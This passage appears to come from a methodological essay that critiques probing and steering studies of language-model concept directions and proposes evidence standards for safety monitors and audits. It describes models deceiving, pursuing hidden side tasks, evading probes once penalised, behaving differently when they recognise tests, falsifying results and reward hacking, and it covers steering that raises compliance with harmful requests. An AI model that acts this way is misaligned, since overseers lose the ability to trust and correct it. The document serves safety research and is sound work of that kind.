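| 6 | 1906 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 | 1929 | 0.39 |

The fourth and fifth components moved the answer more consistently than the first, although PLS extracts the direction with the largest covariance first. Along the first component, the answer dropped to 1619 at intermediate negative shifts and then rose to 1888. This is only one person, and picking the best of six components for him leaves some room for chance. Still, the pattern agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for reading a concept differs from the best one for steering.

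Rank correlation ignores the size of the change. The unedited model gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. Shifts along the first population component changed this to 12,000 at one end and 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth, at the other, yet the rank correlation was 0.98. The direction clearly makes the answer larger or smaller, but this doesn't show that the model looks up a town's population there.

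The shifts may also have been larger than they seem. Heinzerling and Inui chose a range that covers the positions of real activations along each direction, but they applied each shift at five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens, to keep later layers from undoing it. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the shifts add up across layers and their total can exceed anything a real input produces.

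They did not run a matched random control. A large shift along any of many directions might raise the answer at one end and lower it at the other, so a high correlation means little without a comparison to other directions. The effects are probably not all chance, because arbitrary directions would move about half of the properties the wrong way. But they had already fitted PLS to shuffled labels, and repeating the shifts along the resulting directions would have been a sufficient control.

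Heinzerling and Inui also conclude that models encode almost all of this numeric information in two to six dimensions. As explained earlier, the component count is poor evidence for that. It also need not match the number of dimensions that affect the output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared these two numbers for another concept, whether a model's answer is correct. In GPT-2, three PLS components predicted correctness best, while a search for the subspace with the strongest effect on the output did best with five dimensions.

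### Side effects on other quantities

Shifting a model's activations along a birth-year direction should change its answers about birth years and leave unrelated answers alone. Heinzerling and Inui tested this by shifting activations along the direction for one property and asking about both that property and others. In Llama 2 13B, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In Llama 2 7B, the gap was smaller, at 0.65 and 0.53.

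Some side effects are reasonable, such as birth-year shifts moving the death year (with a correlation of 0.68), because people born later usually die later. But real-world correlations cannot explain an average of 0.58 over all pairs, since many of the properties are barely related. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) measured these correlations in Wikidata and found 0.96 for birth and death years, but 0.23 for a place's population and longitude and 0.01 for its elevation and longitude.

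Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model has a shared subspace for "small to large", and that context determines whether a position in it becomes a year or a number of people. They suggest that the larger model combines this subspace with more specific directions. On that reading, the name "birth-year direction" misdescribes much of what the direction does. The identification check therefore fails in the 7-billion-parameter model and gives a mixed result in the 13-billion-parameter one.

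Takagi and colleagues then tested identification in newer Llama and Qwen models. They fitted PLS to the same sets of 1,000 entities and applied each fit to 402 people whose birth year, death year and first year of work were all known. The PLS model for the first year of work predicted birth years better than the one for birth years did.

Partial correlation separates the two properties by measuring how well a prediction follows one while the other is held constant. In Llama 3.1 8B, the birth-year model's predictions had a partial correlation above 0.3 with birth year, controlling for the start of work. The work-start model's predictions had a partial correlation below 0.2 with the start of work and above 0.4 with birth year, so the PLS model for the start of work mostly predicted birth year.

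Even a partial correlation of 0.3 reflects a small difference here, because birth year and the year a career started correlate at 0.98 in Wikidata. A prediction that correlates at 0.82 with birth year and 0.80 with career start has a partial correlation of 0.30 with birth year, controlling for career start. So the birth-year model's predictions may correlate only slightly better with birth year than with career start.

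In a further experiment, Takagi and colleagues put eight questions and answers about other entities before the real question. Larger numbers in these examples raised the number that PLS predicted from the activations, after controlling for the correct answer. The model's answer followed the PLS prediction less closely than the prediction followed the examples, and this gap was wider in larger models. The study contains no interventions, but it suggests that the prediction can change considerably without the answer changing with it.

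### From recalling a year to comparing two

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (October 2024), El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues asked whether models also use such directions to compare facts, as in "Was Cristiano born before Messi?". They kept only people and places whose values Llama 3 8B could give correctly, then posed 5,000 comparisons each for births, deaths and latitudes. The model answered about 75 per cent correctly for births and deaths and 56 per cent for latitudes, while guessing would give 50 per cent on all three.

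PLS with five components predicted each entity's value from the activation at its name, with an R² above 0.8. The paper describes no held-out split for this figure, and the rows are not independent. At most about 3,600 people passed the filter for birth years, and 5,000 comparisons need 10,000 names, so each person appears nearly three times on average. A random split would therefore have put many of the same people in both the training and test sets.

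For the intervention, El-Shangiti and colleagues added the first PLS component to the activation at the second name and counted how many answers changed. In the first half of the network, this changed more answers about births and deaths than a random vector did. The difference was smaller for latitudes. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results for births.

The control was an isotropic random vector, which is an especially weak comparison for a first PLS component because that component tends to lie along directions of high variance. The measure is also flawed because it counts any change of answer as a success. Making the second person younger should turn "no" into "yes", never the reverse, but a shift that only disrupted the model would cause changes both ways and still score well. El-Shangiti and colleagues could fix this with the runs they already had by subtracting the number of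 changes in the wrong direction from the number in the right direction.

Their conclusion that the model extracts both values from a linear subspace and then compares them therefore goes beyond the evidence. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) used a stricter measure for two-digit numbers. It swapped in the score from another input and counted a success only when the model gave the answer implied by that score. The paper found a direction in layer 13 that controls the answer and traced the comparison to 12 neurons in the next two layers. This makes the two-step account more plausible, although the numbers were in the prompt, so the model did not have to recall them.

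The account may not hold for every comparison. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied quantities with units and found that subspaces for the differences between the two numbers and between the two units steered the model's decisions more strongly than subspaces for each quantity's overall size.

Some later papers overstate the original result. El-Shangiti and colleagues write that Heinzerling and Inui "prove that those subspaces are used", and Takagi and colleagues call such subspaces "guaranteed to be causally meaningful". Heinzerling and Inui list the simplicity of their one-dimensional edits among the study's limitations.

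### A truth direction and its features

Tiwari and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while it judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. Their probe follows Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's 2024 method, which regresses the activations on two labels, whether the statement is true and whether it is affirmed or negated, and keeps the coefficients for truth. In balanced data these coefficients give the difference of means, so the vector is a pattern and not a filter, as defined in the section on reading weights. The vector separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

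To find out which parts of the activation this direction reads, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. It approximates an activation as a sum of feature directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its current strength *f*ᵢ, so the probe's score splits into one term per feature:

*w*ᵀ*h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ(*w*ᵀ*d*ᵢ).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used |*w*ᵀ*d*ᵢ|, the alignment of the feature with the probe. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how much a tiny change in the feature's strength would alter that preference. The rankings had a correlation of 0.10 and shared 12 of their top 100 features, which is a small overlap but about 20 times what chance would give.

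They then subtracted sets of features from the activation and counted how many answers flipped. "Shared" features rank highly for both alignment and the gradient, while "probe-only" features rank highly only for alignment. Removing shared features flipped up to 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for probe-only features and 1 per cent for random ones. Reaching 27 per cent required removing 54 shared features. Removing 16 flipped 13 per cent, which is about twice the probe-only figure rather than more than four times.

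The three sets kept the same order in a held-out test. With the probe and the rankings computed on half of the 1,600 statements and the removals tested on the other half, the flip rates were 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 per cent. The shared set's lead shrank to 3.7 percentage points. If the 800 test statements were independent, a 95 per cent interval for that lead would run from about 0.7 to 6.7 points.

A wider comparison, averaged over five samples of 600 statements, changes how the title should be understood.

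| Removed from the activation | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the whole direction flipped more answers than removing any of the sets of 16 features, so the network does use the direction. However, the probe's weights alone were not enough to find the important features. A feature can point along the probe but rarely be active, and removing such a feature changes nothing. The features in the second row were chosen for strength as well as alignment, and only 3 of the 16 are also in the most aligned set.

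### How far the flip rates can be trusted

Choosing features by their gradient favours the shared set, because the gradient is computed from the same preference that decides whether an answer flips. This can't fully explain the shared set's larger effect, since removing the features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4 per cent of answers. The amount removed doesn't explain it either. Removing the shared features had twice the effect of removing the most aligned features, even though the shared features made up 5.7 per cent of the activation's length and the most aligned made up 13.9 per cent.

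The random control is much too weak. Most of the 16 features drawn from 16,384 will be inactive on any given statement, so subtracting them barely changes the activation. Random features with similar strengths would be a fair comparison. Tiwari and colleagues also did not compare removing the whole direction with removing a random one, or train a new probe afterwards to see whether truth was still readable.

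It is also unclear what the direction does in the model. In one test on 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times before any edit, despite the instruction to deceive. Removing shared features changed 86 of these answers to "False" and only 4 of the other 90 to "True". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features could hold information about whether the statement is true or just push the model towards the word "True". Subtracting them entirely, instead of setting them to their average strength, lowers any such push on every statement, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

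In one layer of one model, the effect varied with the subject and with negation. The overall flip rate was 8 per cent in a sample balanced across twelve sets of statements. For Spanish translations, it was 24 per cent for affirmative statements and 13 per cent for negated ones. For classes of animals, no answers flipped on affirmative statements, but 14 per cent flipped on negated ones.

The autoencoder adds its own error. Its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real activations, but this measures similarity across the whole activation, and a probe may depend on the part that is missing. Tiwari and colleagues found such a case in Qwen3-8B with a probe for reward hacking, meaning code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. Reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's margin. Removing 50 selected features flipped 33 per cent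 of the probe's predictions on reconstructed activations and 2 per cent on the real ones.

They also report why they set aside logistic regression. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 at every penalty they tried, but its most important features changed. Of the top 30 features without a penalty, about 23 remained in the top 30 at a weak penalty and about 4 at a strong one. Presenting either list as "the features behind truth" would therefore have described the penalty as much as the model.

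### What each study earns

| Check | Numeric facts (Heinzerling and Inui) | Numeric comparison (El-Shangiti and colleagues) | Truth features (Tiwari and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction on new data | Passed, weakly for elevation | No held-out R² described | Passed |
| Shuffled labels | Passed | Not run | Not run |
| Untrained network | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Names or wording alone | Not run | Not run | Not run |
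| Specific to the named concept | Failed in the 7B model, mixed in the 13B | Not run | Not run |
| Intervention changes the answer | Passed | Passed for births and deaths | Passed |
| Matched random control | Not run | Not run (isotropic only) | Not run (random features only) |
| Refit check | Not run | Not run | Not run |

Of the five claims from the first section, all three studies establish fit, and the studies of the numeric-fact and truth directions also establish prediction. For the truth direction, prediction relies on Tiwari and colleagues' rerun of the probes. Accuracy in that rerun started near chance in the early layers, which would be unlikely if the probes had been scored on the data used to fit them.

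None of the three shows that the network learned its directions, because none compares them with an untrained network or with the text. This matters less for birth years, because only a trained model could give the answers used as labels. For the truth direction, the wording of the statements may account for some of the 0.98.

The studies differ most on identification. The numeric directions did badly when tested for it, and Heinzerling and Inui deserve credit for publishing the side effects alongside the main result. Tiwari and colleagues show that alignment with a probe does not identify the features that matter, but they do not test whether the truth direction represents truth or the answer "True".

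As evidence of use, each study shows that the output is sensitive to its direction for one kind of question. The birth-year intervention is more informative because the answer moves through many steps in a predicted order, while the yes-or-no answer in the truth study can only flip. The truth study has better comparisons because it tests several edits of known size against each other. Neither study shows that a different direction with the same variance would have had less effect.

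## What to require before a safety decision rests on a direction

How much evidence a concept direction needs depends on what someone will do with it. If a company uses a deception direction to pick out conversations for human review, a mistake wastes a reviewer's time or lets a bad conversation through. If the company instead cites the direction as evidence that its model has no hidden aims, a mistake could lead it to release a model that has them.

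### Matching the checks to the use

Existing recommendations mainly concern research claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, report its uncertainty, and test it against computational nulls such as random networks. Eftekharizadeh asks researchers to fix every decision rule before seeing the data that could refute the claim, to analyse the test data only once, and never to choose a layer because an intervention works there.

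The table below is a proposal for extending such recommendations to four practical uses. The checks come from published work, but their assignment to uses is new and rests on the arguments that follow.

| Check | Monitor that flags deception | Claim that a model represents being tested | Steering to change behaviour | Argument that a model lacks a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped held-out data | Yes | Yes | Yes, measuring behaviour | Yes, on models with a planted aim |
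| Whole-pipeline permutation | If the test set is small | Yes | No | Yes |
| Network null | No | Yes | No | Yes, on models without the aim |
| Surface baseline | Yes | Yes | No, but compare with a prompt | Yes |
| Stability across refits | Of the error rates | Of the direction | Of the effect | Of the detection rate |
| Erasure with refit check | No | If the claim includes use | If the goal is removal | If the argument is that training removed the aim |
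| Matched controls | No | If the claim includes use | Yes | For any intervention it cites |
| Shifted data | Yes, at a fixed threshold | Yes | Yes, including side effects | Yes, including other kinds of aim |

A monitor doesn't need the network null, because correct alarms are useful whether the signal comes from training or from the architecture. It doesn't need the permutation test either if it scores well on thousands of independent held-out cases, since chance could not produce such a score. It does need to be compared with a surface baseline and with asking the model directly. The medical truth probes of Mishra and colleagues beat two measures of the model's uncertainty by 6 to 11 points of AUROC, but only matched the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether the answer was correct.

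A network can represent something it does not use, so claiming only that a model represents being tested does not require an intervention. But people usually care about this claim because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would. The claim that recognising a test changes behaviour is about use, so it also needs the intervention checks.

A direction that reliably makes a model more honest is useful for steering, whatever it represents. The main risk is side effects. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits with no obvious link to refusing harmful requests. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4 to 42 per cent. In five of the six models, the size of such effects under one type of attack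 closely followed the overlap between the steering vector and a direction for refusal.

### Does a monitor need a direction that the model uses?

The main objection to the table is that it lets a monitor rely on an unused direction. This can be defended on the grounds that a monitor only has to predict, and recent monitors predict well. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the final reply contains a statement the model should know to be false. To monitor an agent at work, they inserted a question after each action, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for. They then compared the probe's scores for the inserted answers "No" and "Yes".

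They tested these probes on SHADE-Arena, where some agents follow instructions to pursue a hidden side task alongside their assigned one. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agents' actions as text. The comparison left out some commercial models because they blocked too many of the requests. Some of the probes are small transformers that read six layers and many tokens, so there may be no single direction to intervene on. If developers refused to use such a monitor until someone had shown that the agent uses what the probe reads, they would give up a working safeguard.

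The case against relying on an unused correlate is that nothing keeps it tied to the concept. A probe that detects deception only because the deceptive replies in its training data have an evasive tone will miss a confident lie. Further training can also break the link. If developers penalise the model whenever the probe fires, the model can avoid the penalty by changing its tone and continue to deceive. Jayabahu cites Gupta and Jenner (2025), who found that monitors reading individual tokens became highly vulnerable once a model was rewarded for evading them.

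Proof that the network uses a direction would not remove these risks. A network can use a direction on one kind of prompt and not on another, and training can move a computation to a different direction. Testing for the failures themselves is more informative, so a developer should test the monitor on shifted inputs and test it again after each round of training. The developer should also keep the monitor's output out of the training signal. Evidence of use would add some confidence about shifts that nobody can test in advance, such as those in a future model, but it can't replace testing that model when it exists.

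### What happens to probes when the inputs change

Probes for *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, show why the choice of baseline matters. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reported a probe that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.816. A baseline using prompt length scored 0.584, and one using the number of special characters scored 0.598. The paper concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation. But test questions differ from ordinary requests in more than length and punctuation, since they often have a fixed layout, such as a question followed by four options.

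In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's layout from its purpose. The standard probe learned to tell exam questions from casual user requests. The paired probe's training data also included casual lines from a dialogue benchmark, labelled as evaluation, and user requests rewritten as exam questions, labelled as ordinary use. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

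| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe clearly follows the layout, but it is less clear that the paired probe detects evaluation. The opening line of a casual dialogue contains no obvious sign of a test, so the score of 100 per cent probably reflects the style of that benchmark. The paired probe was also trained on all four kinds of prompt. A user request rewritten as a multiple-choice question looks like a test, so a model could reasonably mistake it for one. Devbunova claims only that the usual training data cannot isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

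Deception and truth probes have similar problems. Jayabahu reports that in Kumar (2026), changing only the writing style reduced probes on 27-billion-parameter models to chance, while training on varied styles restored near-perfect detection. Mishra and colleagues found that their probes lost 0.21 AUROC on one new set of exam questions, 0.12 on another, and about 0.10 when only the writing style changed. They consider the probes usable within a dataset but not yet as a standalone safety check across datasets.

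Prompt length is another common shift. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, because averaging over thousands of tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average helped. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini that were informed by this work. None of the improvements did much against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

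Each of these studies varied something its authors had thought of. A broader test is to leave whole datasets out of training. *Latent Undertow* (2026) retrained each type of probe on 28 of 29 datasets and tested it on the remaining one without adjusting the threshold, as would happen if a developer deployed the probe in a new setting. The best type of probe varied across datasets. On one dataset of attacks on agents, a linear probe caught the most attacks, while a more complex design that did better on average caught the fewest. An average over datasets can therefore hide a failure on the dataset that matters.

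### When deception is rare, most alarms are false

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are deceptive and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 2 per cent of the 99,900 honest ones, which is 1,998. The *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, is

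95 / (95 + 1,998) = 4.5 per cent.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095 per cent. Showing a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,150 independent honest conversations with no false alarms.

Real monitors can do worse than this example, even with an excellent AUROC. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified claims by tool-using agents. With the threshold set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the runs that contained falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. If each run had a single turn and one in 1,000 contained falsification, precision would be 2.8 per cent at the first threshold and 1.9 per cent at the second. Precision falls at the stricter threshold because detections drop by two thirds and false alarms only by half. If runs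 had ten turns and errors were independent, a probe that flags 2 per cent of neutral turns would flag at least one turn in 18 per cent of honest runs.

Low precision is acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second look. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange, and a more accurate one examines only the exchanges the first one flags. This cut the computing overhead by a factor of 5.4. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that passed uncertain cases to a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

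In the example with 100,000 conversations, the second stage would examine 2,093. If it confirmed 90 per cent of the correct alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, about 86 correct alarms and 20 false ones would remain, a precision of 81 per cent. This assumes that whatever caused the first stage's false alarms does not also cause errors in the second. The second stage can't recover the five deceptive conversations that the first stage missed, so the first-stage probe should have a low threshold. Nobody should punish a user or shut down a model on that probe's alarm alone.

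Probe scores also need care when read as probabilities. Mishra and colleagues found their raw scores severely miscalibrated, so a score of 0.9 did not mean a 90 per cent chance of being right. Even scores calibrated on equal numbers of true and false answers would be far too high for a class that is rare in practice.

### The table applied to a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports how the company tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It includes an unusually detailed study of evaluation awareness, which here means whether the model recognised its safety audits as tests. If it did, it might have behaved better in them than it would in real use.

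Anthropic computed three directions as differences between average activations. The first came from a single pair of sentences, one saying the assistant is being tested and the other saying it is having a conversation. The other two came from larger sets of generated prompts. One set contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the other contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that don't. For each transcript, Anthropic took the highest score on each direction over 300 tokens, standardised it against real internal coding sessions, and averaged the three results.

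Anthropic compared this probe with two other measures. The first used natural language autoencoders, which pair a language model trained to describe an activation in words with another trained to rebuild the activation from the description. For the second, Anthropic asked the model how likely the transcript was to be a test.

| Check | Evidence in the study of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| New data | Anthropic fitted the directions on short prompts and applied them to full transcripts, where audits generally scored higher than real sessions |
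| Permutation, network null and surface baseline | Not reported |
| Stability | The probe, the autoencoder and the model's own rating had small positive correlations |
| Shifted data | On audits built from real sessions, the probe scored about the same as on real sessions, while the other two measures were clearly higher |
| Matched controls | Five directions from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving or leaving |
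| Refit check | Not reported |

The study supports the claim that something in the activations differs between audits and real sessions, but it does not show that the three directions represent being tested. All the measures rose with how suspicious a scenario seemed. Anthropic takes this as some corroboration, but a measure based on a direction that responds to any strange or dangerous content would rise too. It would have been useful to check whether directions from the unrelated sentence pairs also separate audits from real sessions. If they did, the probe's success would mean much less.

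Anthropic then subtracted each direction during 200 audit scenarios, chosen to include many in which the model had mentioned being tested. Subtracting the direction for behaving differently when observed made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. Subtracting the monitoring direction increased misbehaviour but did not clearly reduce mentions of tests, and subtracting the testing direction had effects no larger than the controls' noise. The controls' effects on misbehaviour were comparable to the first direction's or smaller, so the increase in misbehaviour is weak evidence on its own. The drop in mentions of tests is more specific to the first direction, because the controls did not consistently change how often the model mentioned tests. A stricter control would average over as many generated prompts as the first direction did, but with the labels shuffled.

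By the table's standard, the claim that the model represents being tested is plausible but incomplete, and the claim that this representation improves its behaviour is weaker. Anthropic acknowledges that the measures may disagree because evaluation awareness has several aspects or because the measures are noisy or flawed, and that the directions may include other concepts, such as friendliness. The probes could not support the decision alone, so it is appropriate that Anthropic's confidence in the audits also rests on other evidence, including realistic scenarios from its own work and the behaviour of earlier models after release.

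The same system card describes a probe with a much simpler job. It screens all traffic to Fable 5 for harmful cyber use and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. In a test of software exploitation, the cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Screening doesn't require knowing whether the model uses the direction. For this purpose, the table instead lists the false-alarm rate on ordinary programming and tests against new attacks, which the 407 detections don't provide.

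### Why absence is the hardest claim

A failed search for a hidden aim is weak evidence that the aim is absent if the search was unlikely to find it. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a certain hidden aim, and a test gives false alarms for 5 per cent of models without it. How much a negative result changes that 10 per cent chance depends on how often the test detects the aim when it is present.

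| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden aim after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

In the first row, the test is equally likely to be positive whether or not the model has the aim, so a negative result is no evidence either way. A reader needs an estimate of the detection rate to tell which row applies.

A weak probe can easily produce such an uninformative result. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that Cooney and colleagues (2026) tested probes on models trained to have a hidden goal and found that the probes were ineffective. Hollinsworth and colleagues then used more training data and more flexible probes in the same setting. They compared two models that both denied having a particular goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe separated the two sets with an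 AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials. The activations therefore contained information that the earlier probes had failed to detect.

The choice of tool also affects the result. Anthropic looked for grader awareness, meaning internal signs that the model expects someone to score its work. It found these signs with natural language autoencoders and with probes, but not with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic suggests that its sparse autoencoders may have lacked the relevant features or that its method of interpreting them may have been inadequate. If it had used only sparse autoencoders, the result would have looked like evidence that the model had no grader awareness.

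The choice of transcripts can also hide an aim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a search for differences between what the model wrote and what natural language autoencoders decoded from its activations. It found cases in which the model had invented a test result and its activations apparently encoded that fact, but no sign of significant misalignment. However, the search covered transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. An aim that the monitoring missed, or that appeared later in training, would not have been in the sample. Random sampling doesn't depend on what the monitoring flags, but it needs many transcripts. If an aim affects one transcript in 1,000, a random sample of 500 has a 61 per cent chance of containing no affected transcripts.

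Before taking a probe's failure to find a hidden aim as evidence that a model has none, developers should test the search on models whose aims are known. One team trains several models, only some with a planted aim, and a second team searches them without knowing which are which. The results give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. The planted aims should vary in content and in how training instilled them, and some models should also be trained to conceal their aim. A planted aim may still be easier to find than one that arises by itself, so the measured detection rate is probably too high. A negative probe result should therefore never be the main support for releasing a model, but it can add to other evidence, such as limits on what the model could do if it had a hidden aim.

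### What to report

Some omissions are easy to make and hard to notice, such as how a probe's threshold was chosen. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) fitted one probe per layer and chose each threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms on the same dataset used for scoring. This does not affect AUROC, which needs no threshold, but any accuracy at the chosen threshold would be too optimistic. Readers can allow for this because the paper describes the step.

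The following list is also a proposal, and should fit on one page for most studies.

1. The decision that the direction will inform, and the exact claim the decision needs.
2. The number of rows, the number of independent groups, the number of positive cases in the test set, and how the split kept groups together.
3. The number of coordinates, the layers and tokens, the centring and scaling, and the share of variance in the leading component.
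4. Every layer, method, penalty, component count and set of training prompts that anyone tried, including those abandoned.
5. The rules fixed in advance for choosing the layer, the component count and the threshold, and for deciding whether each check passes.
6. The results of all nulls and baselines, with their spread as well as their averages.
7. How much the direction and its error rates change when refitted on different groups.
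8. For interventions, the layers, the strength, the actual size of the edits, the matched controls, the refit check and the side effects.
9. Detection and false-alarm rates on each shifted dataset at the original threshold, and the precision at the expected base rate.
10. The checks that failed and the checks that nobody ran, listed separately.
11. The model version tested, and the changes that would require a new test.

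The tenth item matters most when a result passes from researchers to managers. In the previous section's truth-probe study, for example, the missing checks were as important as the 0.98 accuracy, but only the accuracy fits in a summary. Eftekharizadeh sets a good example by reporting two methods abandoned during development and the unequal edit sizes that weakened the only positive result.

### The cost, and when to skip the checks

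The statistical checks require few extra resources because researchers can reuse stored activations. Storing 4,096 numbers at two bytes each for 10,000 statements takes 82 megabytes per layer, or 2.6 gigabytes for 32 layers. The exact permutation test of Lenartowicz and Plisiecki avoids refitting, and the 800,000 fits in the earlier nested cross-validation example would take a little over two hours at 10 milliseconds each.

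Other checks take more work. Every random network has to process all the inputs again, and every intervention and control requires new model outputs. Collecting realistic shifted data and training models with planted aims can take months. Testing on shifted data can still take far fewer resources than training on it. Kramár and colleagues left long prompts out of training because including them would have required more than ten times the resources, but they tested on them. To limit the work, the table requires the most demanding checks only for claims about use, for steering and for arguments from absence. A developer who lacks the resources for those checks can still use the direction as a monitor.

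Exploratory work should be exempt from most of the list. Researchers need to look at many directions quickly, and most ideas will fail before a full set of controls would be worth running. Requiring every check at this stage would also encourage people to study only the concepts they already expect to find. Researchers should still call the result exploratory and record how many directions, layers and methods they tried, since both take almost no effort. The exemption should end when someone wants to cite the result in a system card or a release decision. The researchers then need to fix the direction and the rules, and run the required checks on data they did not use in the exploration.
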